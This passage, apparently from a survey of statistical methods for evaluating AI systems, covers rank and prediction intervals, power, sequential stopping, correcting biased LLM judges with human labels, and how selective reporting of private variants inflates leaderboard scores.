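Another way to calculate rank intervals is to resample the instances many times, rank the systems in each resample and take the middle 95% of each system's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini tested this method in simulations with 10 or 30 models and 10 or 200 scores per model. In some simulations, they created ties by replacing a share of the true scores with their average. If three systems tie for first, each holds ranks 1 to 3, and its interval counts as correct only if it contains all three ranks.

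| Method | Average coverage without ties | Average coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap ranks | 0.984 | 0.661 |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 0.999 | 0.984 |

The bootstrap fails because it starts from the observed scores, which chance has already spread out. If ten systems are equally good, the one that happens to score highest will rarely fall to tenth place in a resample, so its interval leaves out ranks it should contain.

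Collecting more data does not solve this problem. The chance gaps between tied systems shrink, but so does the variation between resamples. In the simulations with 30 uncorrelated models and a 95% target, coverage with ties was about 57% with either 10 or 200 scores per model.

The pairwise method is more reliable than the bootstrap, but its intervals are wider. With 30 uncorrelated models, 10 scores each and no ties, its 95% intervals were more than twice as wide as the bootstrap's. Exact ties may also be rare among real systems. A near tie leaves each system with a single true rank, which an interval can contain more easily than a range of ranks. But an evaluator usually cannot rule out ties in advance, and the bootstrap's intervals are least reliable when several systems are hard to tell apart.

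### Ranks on a new task

A confidence interval for a system's average rank over many tasks can be narrow even if the system's rank varies a lot from task to task. A user with a new task needs a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the rank on that task.

Neuhof and Benjamini build one from the rank intervals for T observed tasks. Suppose a system has these intervals on seven tasks: 1–3, 2–4, 2–4, 3–5, 3–6, 4–7 and 6–9. With a between-task error rate a of 0.5, the calculation is:

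1. Sort the best ranks: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6. Take the one in position (T + 1) × a/2, rounded down. Here that is position 2, which holds rank 2.
2. Sort the worst ranks: 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9. Take the one in position (T + 1) × (1 − a/2), rounded up. Here that is position 6, which holds rank 7.
3. The prediction interval is 2–7.

The method assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the observed ones. Its best rank is therefore equally likely to fall in any of the eight positions among the eight tasks, so it has at most a 2/8 chance of lying below the second of the observed best ranks. The same applies at the other end. These two chances add up to at most 0.5, and the new task's own rank interval has an error rate of usually 0.05, so the guaranteed coverage is 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 45%.

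That guarantee is weak, and a stronger one requires many tasks. If the between-task error rate is below 2/(T + 1), the method runs out of positions and returns the trivial limits of first and last place. With five tasks, as for X and Y, the guarantee cannot exceed about 62%. Even with an error rate of 0.01 for the rank intervals, 95% coverage requires at least 49 tasks.

Actual coverage was higher in the simulations. With a = 0.5, the intervals contained the ranks on unseen tasks between 69% and 99% of the time on average, depending on the conditions. Intervals from the lowest to the highest rank over all tasks had higher coverage, but they kept widening as tasks were added. The prediction intervals stayed about the same width, since adding tasks does not make a system's rank vary less.

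Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to TabArena, which compares models that make predictions from tables of data. They used 44 models and treated each of 51 datasets as a task. One version of a nearest-neighbour model ranked above five other models on the leaderboard's Elo scores, but the rank intervals placed every version of it among the worst.

Two leading models, RealMLP and CAT, had identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CAT's rank was uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's was precise on some and uncertain on others. RealMLP had narrower rank intervals on regression tasks, where the model predicts a number. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that RealMLP would probably outperform CAT on a new regression task, but the narrower intervals alone don't show this, since a narrow interval can surround a poor rank.

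They also tested the method on 15 language models, using 47 MMLU subjects to build the intervals and 10 others to check them. Average coverage reached the guaranteed 45% for every model.

The method requires a score for every model on every task. It also discards how much one model outscores another, so Neuhof and Benjamini recommend reporting the scores next to the rank intervals.

### A margin of practical equivalence

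With enough data, a grid can separate systems whose differences are too small to matter. A *margin of practical equivalence* is the largest difference that the evaluator is willing to ignore. The evaluator tests whether one system is better by more than this margin, rather than whether it is better at all.

Neuhof and Benjamini compared models on MMLU using a subject, a prompt or a single answer as the unit. When they used a margin of two percentage points of accuracy, the rank intervals overlapped for all three units, although single answers had separated all 15 models without a margin.

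For win probabilities, an interval has to lie entirely outside the margin around 0.5 to show a difference large enough to matter. On a metric that marks answers right or wrong, a two-point lead in accuracy corresponds to a win probability of 0.51. Suppose the users of systems A to E ignore any win probability between 0.45 and 0.55. With the corrected half-width of 0.077, a system needs an observed share above 0.627 for its whole interval to lie above 0.55. Four pairs qualify: A against D, and A, B and C against E. B's lead over D and D's lead over E are decided, but they might be too small to matter.

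Counting only those four verdicts widens the rank intervals to 1–3 for A, 1–4 for B and C, 2–5 for D and 4–5 for E.

A pair that fails this test has been shown equivalent only if its whole interval lies inside the margin, which here runs from 0.45 to 0.55. The corrected interval for A against B runs from 0.453 to 0.607, so A's advantage might be negligible or substantial. With 500 comparisons, none of the ten pairs can be shown equivalent, because each interval is 0.154 wide and the margin is only 0.10 wide.

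Neuhof and Benjamini allow the evaluator to choose the margin from the data, provided the evaluator sets the margin on one part of the data and tests the systems on another. Otherwise, an evaluator could pick a margin just below the lower end of the interval for a favoured system's lead.

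## What interval width says about further comparisons

When a pair is undecided, the evaluator can run more comparisons or accept the uncertainty. Himmi and colleagues suggest using the width of the interval to choose. They treat a narrow interval as the sign of a reliable comparison and a wide one as a reason to compare the two systems on more tasks. But whether a pair is decided depends on the distance between the estimate and 0.5 as well as on the width. Four invented results with Hoeffding's 95% interval cover the combinations:

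| Comparisons | Share won | Interval | Verdict | Reason to run more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.581 to 0.619 | Decided | None, for most purposes |
| 5,000 | 0.505 | 0.486 to 0.524 | Undecided | A tiny lead would matter |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.708 to 1 | Decided | The size of the lead matters |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.328 to 0.712 | Undecided | Almost nothing is known yet |

The advice works for the first and last rows. In the third row the interval is wide, yet 50 comparisons were enough to show which system is better. In the second row the interval is narrow but doesn't show which system is better. However, it lies within the margin of practical equivalence given earlier, 0.45 to 0.55, so an evaluator who uses that margin can stop collecting comparisons.

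The advice has another problem when the interval is Hoeffding's, as in the paper. The half-width, √(ln(2/alpha)/(2n)), depends only on the number of comparisons, n, and the error rate, alpha. On a benchmark with no missing scores, every pair has the same n, so all the intervals are equally wide and width cannot be used to choose which pair needs more work. Width also doesn't depend on how much the tasks disagree. The half-width for X and Y is 0.061 with shares that range from 0.42 to 0.71, and it would be the same if X had won exactly 56 instances of every task. Running 5,000 instances of Task 1 alone would reduce the half-width to 0.019 but provide no evidence about the other tasks.

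### How many comparisons a lead requires

Let d be the distance of the estimate from 0.5. Setting the half-width equal to d and solving for n gives the number of comparisons at which the pair becomes decided:

Hoeffding: n = ln(2/alpha) / (2d²)

Normal: n = 1.96² × 0.25 / d²

The normal formula uses 0.25, the variance of one comparison between evenly matched systems without ties. For an estimate 0.06 from 0.5, like X's, Hoeffding's interval needs 513 comparisons to exclude 0.5, and the normal interval needs about 267. X and Y had 500 comparisons, so the normal interval excluded 0.5 and Hoeffding's did not. A lead one third as large, 0.02, needs about nine times as many comparisons, about 4,612 for Hoeffding's interval and 2,401 for the normal interval.

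If 60% of comparisons are ties, the variance falls to about 0.10, and the normal interval needs only 107 comparisons for a lead of 0.06. Hoeffding's formula still gives 513.

### Power

These numbers are based on the assumption that the estimate will equal the true win probability, p. If p is 0.56 and the evaluator runs 267 comparisons, about half of all samples will give an estimate below 0.56, and their intervals will include 0.5. The *power*, or chance of detecting a true difference of a given size, is therefore only about 50%. Low power also exaggerates the leads that are detected. Among samples whose intervals exclude 0.5, the average estimate is about 0.584.

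Evaluators often aim for 80% power. A normal variable falls no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so for the estimate to exceed 1.96 standard errors in 80% of samples, the true lead must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The required n grows with the square of this multiple, so it is (2.80/1.96)², or about two, times the n at which the true lead equals 1.96 standard errors.

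| True win probability | Normal, about 50% power | Normal, 80% power | Hoeffding, about 50% power | Hoeffding, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 267 | 546 | 513 | 880 |
| 0.52 | 2,401 | 4,906 | 4,612 | 7,912 |

With 500 comparisons and a true p of 0.56, the Wilson interval would exclude 0.5 about 78% of the time and the Hoeffding interval about 48% of the time.

For differences between average scores, Miller gives the same formula with the variance of the paired difference:

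n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d_i) / δ²,

where d_i is the difference on one question and δ is the smallest average difference the evaluator wants to detect. With a variance of 1/9, from Miller's earlier example of two correlated models, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. If the number of questions is fixed, the formula can be solved for δ instead. The equivalent calculation for 500 wins and losses gives a smallest detectable win probability of about 0.563.

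Some power calculators make it easy to arrive at about half the required sample size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose answers have a correlation of 0.30. The paired test needs 1,028 questions. A user who takes the unpaired sample size per model from any of three common sources and multiplies it by 1 − 0.30 gets 515, because the sources' figure reflects the variance of one model's scores instead of the variance of the difference between the two models' scores.

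Kotawala also proposes a measure for published rankings, a ratio that divides the number of questions in the benchmark by the number needed for 80% power at the observed gap. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points with a P value of 0.049, but the ratio was only about one half. Among 40 pairs from a public leaderboard, the ratio was below 1 for all seven pairs with gaps of up to two points and above 1 for all 23 pairs with gaps of more than five.

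Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the ratio is just a rescaled P value. It also depends on the observed gap, which is noisy. When planning a test, the evaluator should enter the smallest lead that would matter to users, not the lead observed in a pilot.

### The simulation of decided pairs

Himmi and colleagues simulated how the number of decided pairs grows with the number of comparisons. They drew scores for 20 systems from bell-like distributions of equal width, with the centres of neighbouring systems φ apart. A system then beats one k places below it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−φk)), which is a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced strengths. They counted the decided pairs after 100, 300 and 500 comparisons, at error levels of 0.1 and 0.01. Widely spaced systems needed fewer comparisons.

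The formulas show how large the effect should be. A pair is decided more often than not if its true lead over 0.5 exceeds the half-width. When φ is 0.1, neighbours have a win probability of 0.525, and this many of the 190 pairs meet the condition with the paper's half-width:

| Comparisons per pair | Error level 0.1 | Error level 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 91 |
| 300 | 153 | 136 |
| 500 | 171 | 153 |

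The remaining pairs are close neighbours, and adjacent systems would need about 1,850 comparisons per pair at the 0.1 level. When φ is 1, even neighbours have a win probability of 0.73, and 100 comparisons per pair are enough to decide all 190 pairs at either level. When φ is 0, all the systems are equal, so any decision that one system is better is wrong.

In this simulation, a system's scores follow the same distribution on every task, so a hundred comparisons from one task are as informative as a hundred from different tasks. Real tasks are rarely this interchangeable, which makes the counts too optimistic for claims about new tasks.

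### More tasks or more instances

When a claim extends to new tasks, the variance of the average share has two parts:

Var = B/T + W/(T × m).

B is the variance of the true win probability across tasks, W is the variance of a single comparison within a task, T is the number of tasks, and m is the number of instances per task. More instances per task reduce only the uncertainty from W, while more tasks also reduce the uncertainty from B.

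For X and Y, the five shares have a variance of 0.01375. Sampling 100 instances per task accounts for about 0.0024 of it, so B is about 0.0114 and W about 0.235. These values predict the standard error of other designs:

| Tasks | Instances per task | Total comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.026 |

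Using ten times as many instances barely reduces the standard error, because B/T alone keeps it at 0.048 or above. Doubling the number of tasks reduces it far more and takes only a fifth as many comparisons. The last design halves the standard error without any extra comparisons. If all 500 comparisons came from different tasks, the standard error would fall to 0.022, the same value as in the pooled calculation, which treated them as independent.

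New tasks can cost more than new instances, since someone has to write them and choose a metric. For a fixed budget, the best number of instances per task is √(W/B × cost of a task / cost of an instance). If preparing a task costs as much as running 100 instances, the best number for comparing X and Y is about 45 instances per task.

About 18 tasks of 100 instances would be enough to decide the pair if the mean stayed at 0.56 and the standard deviation at 0.117. The half-width would then be 2.110 × 0.117/√18 = 0.058, just below the lead of 0.06. As before, 18 tasks would give only about 50% power, and 80% power would take about 32. Both forecasts are rough because five tasks give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the shares are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.34. Deciding the pair would take 8 tasks at the low end of that interval and more than 120 at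 the high end.

Large benchmarks can have the same problem. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the fourth and fifth models differed by 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect this gap with 80% power. But the gap varied so much between the 14 subjects that accounting for the variation raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark's 12,032. This figure assumes that new questions come from new subjects of the same size, which means 16 subjects instead of 14. By the variance formula, adding questions from the same 14 subjects would never be enough, because the variation between subjects is too large.

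### The result on one new task

A user with a single new task needs a prediction interval for X's share on that task. If shares are normally distributed across tasks, the interval is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/T),

where s is the standard deviation of the observed shares and t is the multiplier from the t distribution. The 1 under the root represents the variation of the new task itself, and 1/T represents the uncertainty in the average. For X and Y the half-width is 2.776 × 0.117 × √1.2 = 0.357, so the 95% prediction interval for a new task with 100 instances runs from about 0.20 to 0.92.

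Even with unlimited tasks, this interval would narrow only to about 0.33 to 0.79. If the new task also had unlimited instances, it would have no sampling error, but the interval would still run from 0.35 to 0.77. The evaluator would then know that X is better on average, but Y would still be better on about 29% of tasks. A wide prediction interval can therefore reflect real differences between tasks, which more testing cannot remove. Knowing which kinds of task favour Y would help this user more than a more precise average.

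### Sampling the pairs with the most to gain

Arena's 2024 sampling rule puts the advice about width into a formula. At each step, *Chatbot Arena* chooses a pair at random, with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink its interval:

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where v is the estimated variance for that pair and n is the number of votes it already has. If two pairs have the same v, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400. The rule does not simply take the pair with the largest expected reduction. Every pair keeps some chance of selection, which the paper's weighting of votes requires.

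In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, estimating the win matrix to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random sampling. The benefit was much smaller for the Bradley-Terry scores, where a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200, probably because each score draws on votes from many pairs, so neglecting one pair does less harm.

Sampling pairs with wide intervals makes the win matrix more precise, but it can waste votes if the goal is a ranking. A pair that stands at 45 wins to 5 may keep getting votes, because 50 votes leave a wide interval, while a close pair with 400 votes remains undecided. An evaluator who wants to know which system in each pair is better would stop sampling the first pair and continue with the second. But letting the results determine when to stop changes the error rate.

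### Stopping when the result looks decisive

If an evaluator compares two equally good systems and calculates an ordinary 95% interval after every batch, the chance that at least one interval excludes a win rate of 0.5 is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks. It is about 19% with ten checks and 37% with a hundred. If the comparisons and checks continue without limit, an interval that wrongly excludes 0.5 is certain to appear eventually.

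Even when two systems are equally good, the observed win rate fluctuates as results arrive, sometimes far enough from 0.5 to look significant. An evaluator who fixes the sample size in advance checks the win rate only once. One who keeps adding comparisons until the interval excludes 0.5 stops at the first large enough fluctuation, before later results can reverse it.

The width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on the sample size, so an evaluator who collects data until the half-width is 0.03 could have named the final sample size in advance. Following the advice of Himmi and colleagues literally therefore does not inflate the error rate, but collecting more data only for the undecided cells of a grid and then retesting them inflates it.

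One solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and use a larger multiplier at each one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, known in clinical trials as group sequential testing, to models that process images and text. For five checks at an overall error rate of 5%, the multiplier is 2.41 instead of 1.96.

Depending on the goal, Arviv and colleagues' software can stop an evaluation when a difference is significant, when the interval is narrow enough, when two models are equivalent within a margin, or when a useful difference has become unlikely. On a leaderboard of 206 models, stopping once each model's interval reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. The method doesn't correct for the number of models compared, so an evaluator who uses it for a whole ranking has to add a correction.

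### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that the probability that any of them misses the true value is at most alpha. The evaluator can therefore check the interval after every comparison and stop for any reason, without planning the checks in advance.

The construction uses imaginary gamblers, as Khosravi and Huo do for rankings, but here one gambler bets against each candidate value of p. The sequence keeps every candidate whose gambler has never reached 20 times the starting capital. The gambler who bets against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level.

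For wins and losses, one version has a simple formula. The gambler divides the starting capital evenly among bets suited to every possible win probability. After w wins in n comparisons, the capital is

1 / ((n + 1) × P(w wins in n comparisons, given the candidate value)).

For 280 wins in 500, this leaves the candidates between 0.483 and 0.635. The intervals for X and Y, still treating the instances as independent, show the cost of each freedom to check:

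| Checks allowed | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One, planned | Wilson | 0.516 to 0.603 |
| Five, planned | Group sequential | 0.506 to 0.614 |
| Any number | Confidence sequence | 0.483 to 0.635 |

If X's share stayed at 0.56, this sequence would exclude 0.5 after about 850 comparisons. Many of those comparisons are needed because p is not known in advance. A gambler who knew that p was 0.56 would bet 12% of the capital on X every time, multiplying it by 1.12 after a win and by 0.88 after a loss. If a second gambler bets on Y, the threshold for each must be 40 times the starting capital to keep the total error rate at 5%. The first would reach that threshold after about 511 comparisons on average, almost the same number as Hoeffding's formula gives.

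For MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, Kotawala estimated that a test allowing continuous checking needs 2.15 times as many questions to reach 80% power as a test with one planned check. A fixed sample size is therefore better for an evaluator who can set one and wait for the results. Confidence sequences are more useful when results keep arriving with no set end, or when comparisons with a clear difference could stop early.

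Khosravi and Huo used the stored results of 395 models to measure how much evaluation early stopping can save. They stopped evaluating each model once there was enough data to tell whether it was in the top three. This took 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation, because most of the models were far below third place. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%. Early stopping saves more when more systems are far from the cutoff, and it may save nothing when comparing two similar systems.

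*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also chooses which prompts to use. A sorting algorithm selects the next pair of models, and two gamblers, one for each model, bet on human judgments until one has enough capital for a verdict. A language model predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference, and the method selects those prompts more often. To keep the target unchanged, it multiplies the capital by the prompt's probability in the target population divided by its probability of selection. A poor prediction can then delay the verdict but does not raise the error rate. The method produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. The usual capital threshold limits the chance of choosing the worse model. If the two models may be exactly tied, the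 threshold must double to limit the chance of declaring either one better.

None of these methods corrects for running the tasks in an unrepresentative order. Khosravi and Huo therefore require a random order of questions on a fixed benchmark. Suppose the evaluator of X and Y ran Task 1 first, where X won 71 of 100 instances. The gambler who stakes 12% on X would finish that task with 77 times the starting capital, above the threshold of 40, and the evaluation would stop with a verdict for X. With all 500 instances, the same gambler would finish with 37 times the starting capital. The early verdict would be valid for Task 1, but the evaluator would have no data on the two tasks where Y did better.

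## Errors the interval does not include

Every interval so far assumes that the recorded winner of each comparison is the true winner. If the judge is a language model that tends to favour Y, X's share falls below p, and running more comparisons does not change the gap. As n grows, the interval narrows around the wrong value, as it did when filled-in scores held X's share at 0.80, and coverage falls.

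### A judge that favours Y

Suppose people would prefer X's response in 56% of comparisons, but a judge model picks the winners instead. When people prefer X, the judge picks Y 25% of the time. When people prefer Y, it picks X only 10% of the time. The judge's expected share for X is

0.56 × 0.75 + 0.44 × 0.10 = 0.464.

The judge agrees with people in about 82% of comparisons, yet it puts the better system behind. The table gives a typical Wald interval at each sample size, its coverage of the true value (0.56), and the chance that the whole interval lies below 0.5:

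| Comparisons | Typical 95% interval | Coverage | Chance of a verdict for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 to 0.562 | 51% | 11% |
| 500 | 0.420 to 0.508 | 1% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 0.442 to 0.486 | 0% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.454 to 0.474 | 0% | Almost 100% |

With 100 comparisons the pair is usually undecided, which is at least harmless. With 2,000 the evaluator will probably conclude that Y is better.

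The reversal comes from the unequal error rates. If both rates equal e, the judge gives X a share of 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). This share is closer to 0.5 than p is, but it stays on the same side as long as e is below one half. A judge with an 18% error rate in both directions would give X a share of 0.538.

Unequal rates are likely in practice. Arawjo notes that judge models tend to prefer longer responses, more confident ones and their own. If Y writes longer responses than X, the judge's mistakes will mostly benefit Y.

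High agreement with people does not rule out this kind of bias. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, tests on raw judge scores were most likely to show a false difference when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a consistent judge with a small bias agrees well with people, but its consistency makes the bias statistically significant. For right-or-wrong marks, higher agreement lowered the risk, but the false-positive rate could still reach about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

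### Correcting the share with human labels

An evaluator can measure the judge's errors by asking people to judge a random sample of the comparisons. Suppose people label 250 comparisons between X and Y, and another 2,000 have only the judge's verdict. People prefer X in 140 of the 250. The judge picks X in 105 of those 140 and in 11 of the other 110.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Let s be the judge's share for X in the unlabelled comparisons, a the rate at which the judge picks X when people prefer X, and b the rate at which it picks Y when people prefer Y. Then

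p̂ = (s + b − 1)/(a + b − 1).

Here this is (0.464 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.56. The variance includes the uncertainty in all three rates:

Var = [s(1 − s)/n + p̂² a(1 − a)/m_X + (1 − p̂)² b(1 − b)/m_Y] / (a + b − 1)²,

where n is 2,000, m_X is 140 and m_Y is 110. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples. The denominator is the weak point of this method. A judge that guesses at random has a + b = 1, and as a judge approaches that level, the variance grows without limit.

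*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the human labels instead. Let h be the human share for X in the labelled sample and s_L the judge's share in the same sample. The estimate is

p̂ = h + λ(s − s_L).

If the labelled sample is random, s and s_L have the same expected value, so their difference averages zero however biased the judge is. The difference only corrects for the luck of the draw. If the judge picks X more often in the labelled sample than elsewhere, that sample probably favoured X, and the estimate comes down. Basic PPI sets λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, about 0.57 here. With m human labels and n unlabelled comparisons, that variance is

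Var = [p(1 − p)/m] × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)],

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. In this example ρ² is 0.42. The possible 95% intervals are:

| Data and method | Interval for p |
|---|---|
| 2,000 judge verdicts, uncorrected | 0.442 to 0.486 |
| 250 human labels only | 0.498 to 0.622 |
| Both, Rogan-Gladen | 0.480 to 0.640 |
| Both, PPI | 0.504 to 0.616 |
| Both, PPI++ | 0.511 to 0.609 |

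The PPI++ interval is more than twice as wide as the uncorrected one, but it has the right centre and is enough to conclude that X is better. It is as narrow as an interval from about 398 human labels. Unlimited judge verdicts would raise that number only to 430, because the precision still depends on the 250 human labels. The Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the one computed from the human labels alone.

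The Rogan-Gladen estimator has an advantage over PPI when the labels come from an older dataset. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased if the proportion of true wins differs between the labelled and unlabelled comparisons, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI becomes biased in that case.

Arawjo recommends using at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each system and tuning the judge's prompt on other data. If the prompt is tuned on the labelled items, the judge fits them unusually well and the correction is too small. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2.

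In one of Arawjo's synthetic examples, new instructions improved a system's responses by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened them, and the judge gave longer responses higher scores. The judge's scores on 60 items showed a difference of −0.08 points. Correcting this estimate with human marks for 15 of those items under each version gave a difference of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

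### How well the corrected intervals cover

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan-Gladen interval on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes as the truth. They used a random tenth of the votes for calibration and repeated the split 100 times. For the win rates of six older models, the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time and were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. For most true values in their simulations, intervals from raw verdicts almost never contained the true value. None of the seven judges they measured on the Arena data was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a smaller variance than an estimate from human labels alone.

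Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on three pairs of models from the same site, each with Claude Opus 4 on one side. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals performed as follows:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
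| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The uncorrected intervals did well only where the judge's errors canceled out. PPI++ is the best of the corrections, but the judges added little precision. Each split had only 41 to 49 human labels, and the Wald formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from those labels alone.

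Correction can also go wrong when a judge grades each system's answers separately and the evaluator subtracts the two accuracies. It is tempting to measure the judge's error rates on one system and reuse them for the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results for Gemma minus Qwen were:

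| Method | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates to correct both models' scores made the wrong answer worse, because the judge was much better at grading Qwen than Gemma. For Gemma, a + b − 1 was only 0.09, which is close to guessing. PPI++ found the right winner, but its interval did not contain the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting a + b − 1 for each system, with an interval for the difference between the two values. A difference near zero does not guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in a + b − 1 included zero,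 yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

The extra uncertainty from calibration can make a comparison inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied a separate correction to each of two conditions, and the interval for the difference between them included zero once it allowed for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

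### Disagreement between judges

An evaluator without human labels can still measure how much the result depends on the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats that choice as a source of variance alongside items and prompt wordings, and calls the whole *total evaluation error*. With n items, v wordings and g judges, the main terms in the variance of an average score are

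Var = V(item)/n + V(prompt)/v + V(judge)/g + V(item × judge)/(n × g) + V(prompt × judge)/(v × g).

The item × judge term captures disagreement between judges about particular items, and the prompt × judge term captures differences in how wording affects each judge. Adding items shrinks only the terms with n in the denominator. With one judge and one wording, the other terms stay at full size.

Messing estimated these terms for AILuminate, a benchmark for the safety of models' responses, using 141 items and three judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, item × judge for 16.7% and prompt × judge for 12.4%. Differences between items in the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected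 intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide.

To test coverage, Messing had three judges score 4,676 Chatbot Arena battles under five prompt wordings. The ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 battles, but only 78% with 2,000. The corrected interval's coverage stayed at 95% or above. The test used the average over all 15 combinations, 0.389, as the true value, rather than the human vote. It therefore shows that the corrected interval accounts for disagreement among judges, but does not show that the judges are right. If all three prefer long responses, averaging them leaves that bias in place. Messing accepts that checking correctness needs outside evidence. With five-point ratings, averaging did improve agreement with individual human votes somewhat, from 67.0% to 72.5%.

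An evaluator can estimate the variance terms from a small pilot that crosses a few items, wordings and judges, then use the formula to predict the standard error of other designs before paying for them. For AILuminate, going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

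The best plan depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge, a pilot of 30 questions indicated that most of the variance came from differences between questions. Messing's plan therefore added questions until the pool of 200 ran out, then added wordings. Asking each question three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error for the same number of calls.

Messing also recalculated the intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose published intervals include only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. The published intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between agent programs, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs, although requiring no overlap is a stricter standard than testing the difference.

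### The best of many private variants

Developers can bias a leaderboard by testing many versions of a system and publishing only the best score, even if every vote is accurate. The best score is never lower than the first version's score and is sometimes higher, so it is higher on average.

Suppose a developer privately tests 27 variants, all as good as Y, in 500 separate comparisons each against Y. Each variant's share of wins has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.022. The highest of the 27 shares is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.545. Each variant's interval has 95% coverage, but the interval around the highest share contains 0.5 only about half the time. A reader who sees only that interval cannot tell that the developer tested 26 other variants.

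A reader who knew about all 27 could apply a Bonferroni correction, which increases the half-width from 0.044 to 0.070. A simpler remedy is to test the chosen variant again on new comparisons and report only those results, because the luck that got it chosen does not carry over.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. In battles collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They found 16 more from Meta on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

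Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The paper's simulation of the gain from private testing is less reliable. The summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, but the text puts it at about 50 points for 20. These figures are inconsistent because the gain cannot fall as the number of variants rises.

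### Arena's reply and its policy since

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. LMArena estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is a legitimate use of a benchmark. That is fair where the variants really differ, but in a noisy test the highest score depends on luck as well as quality.

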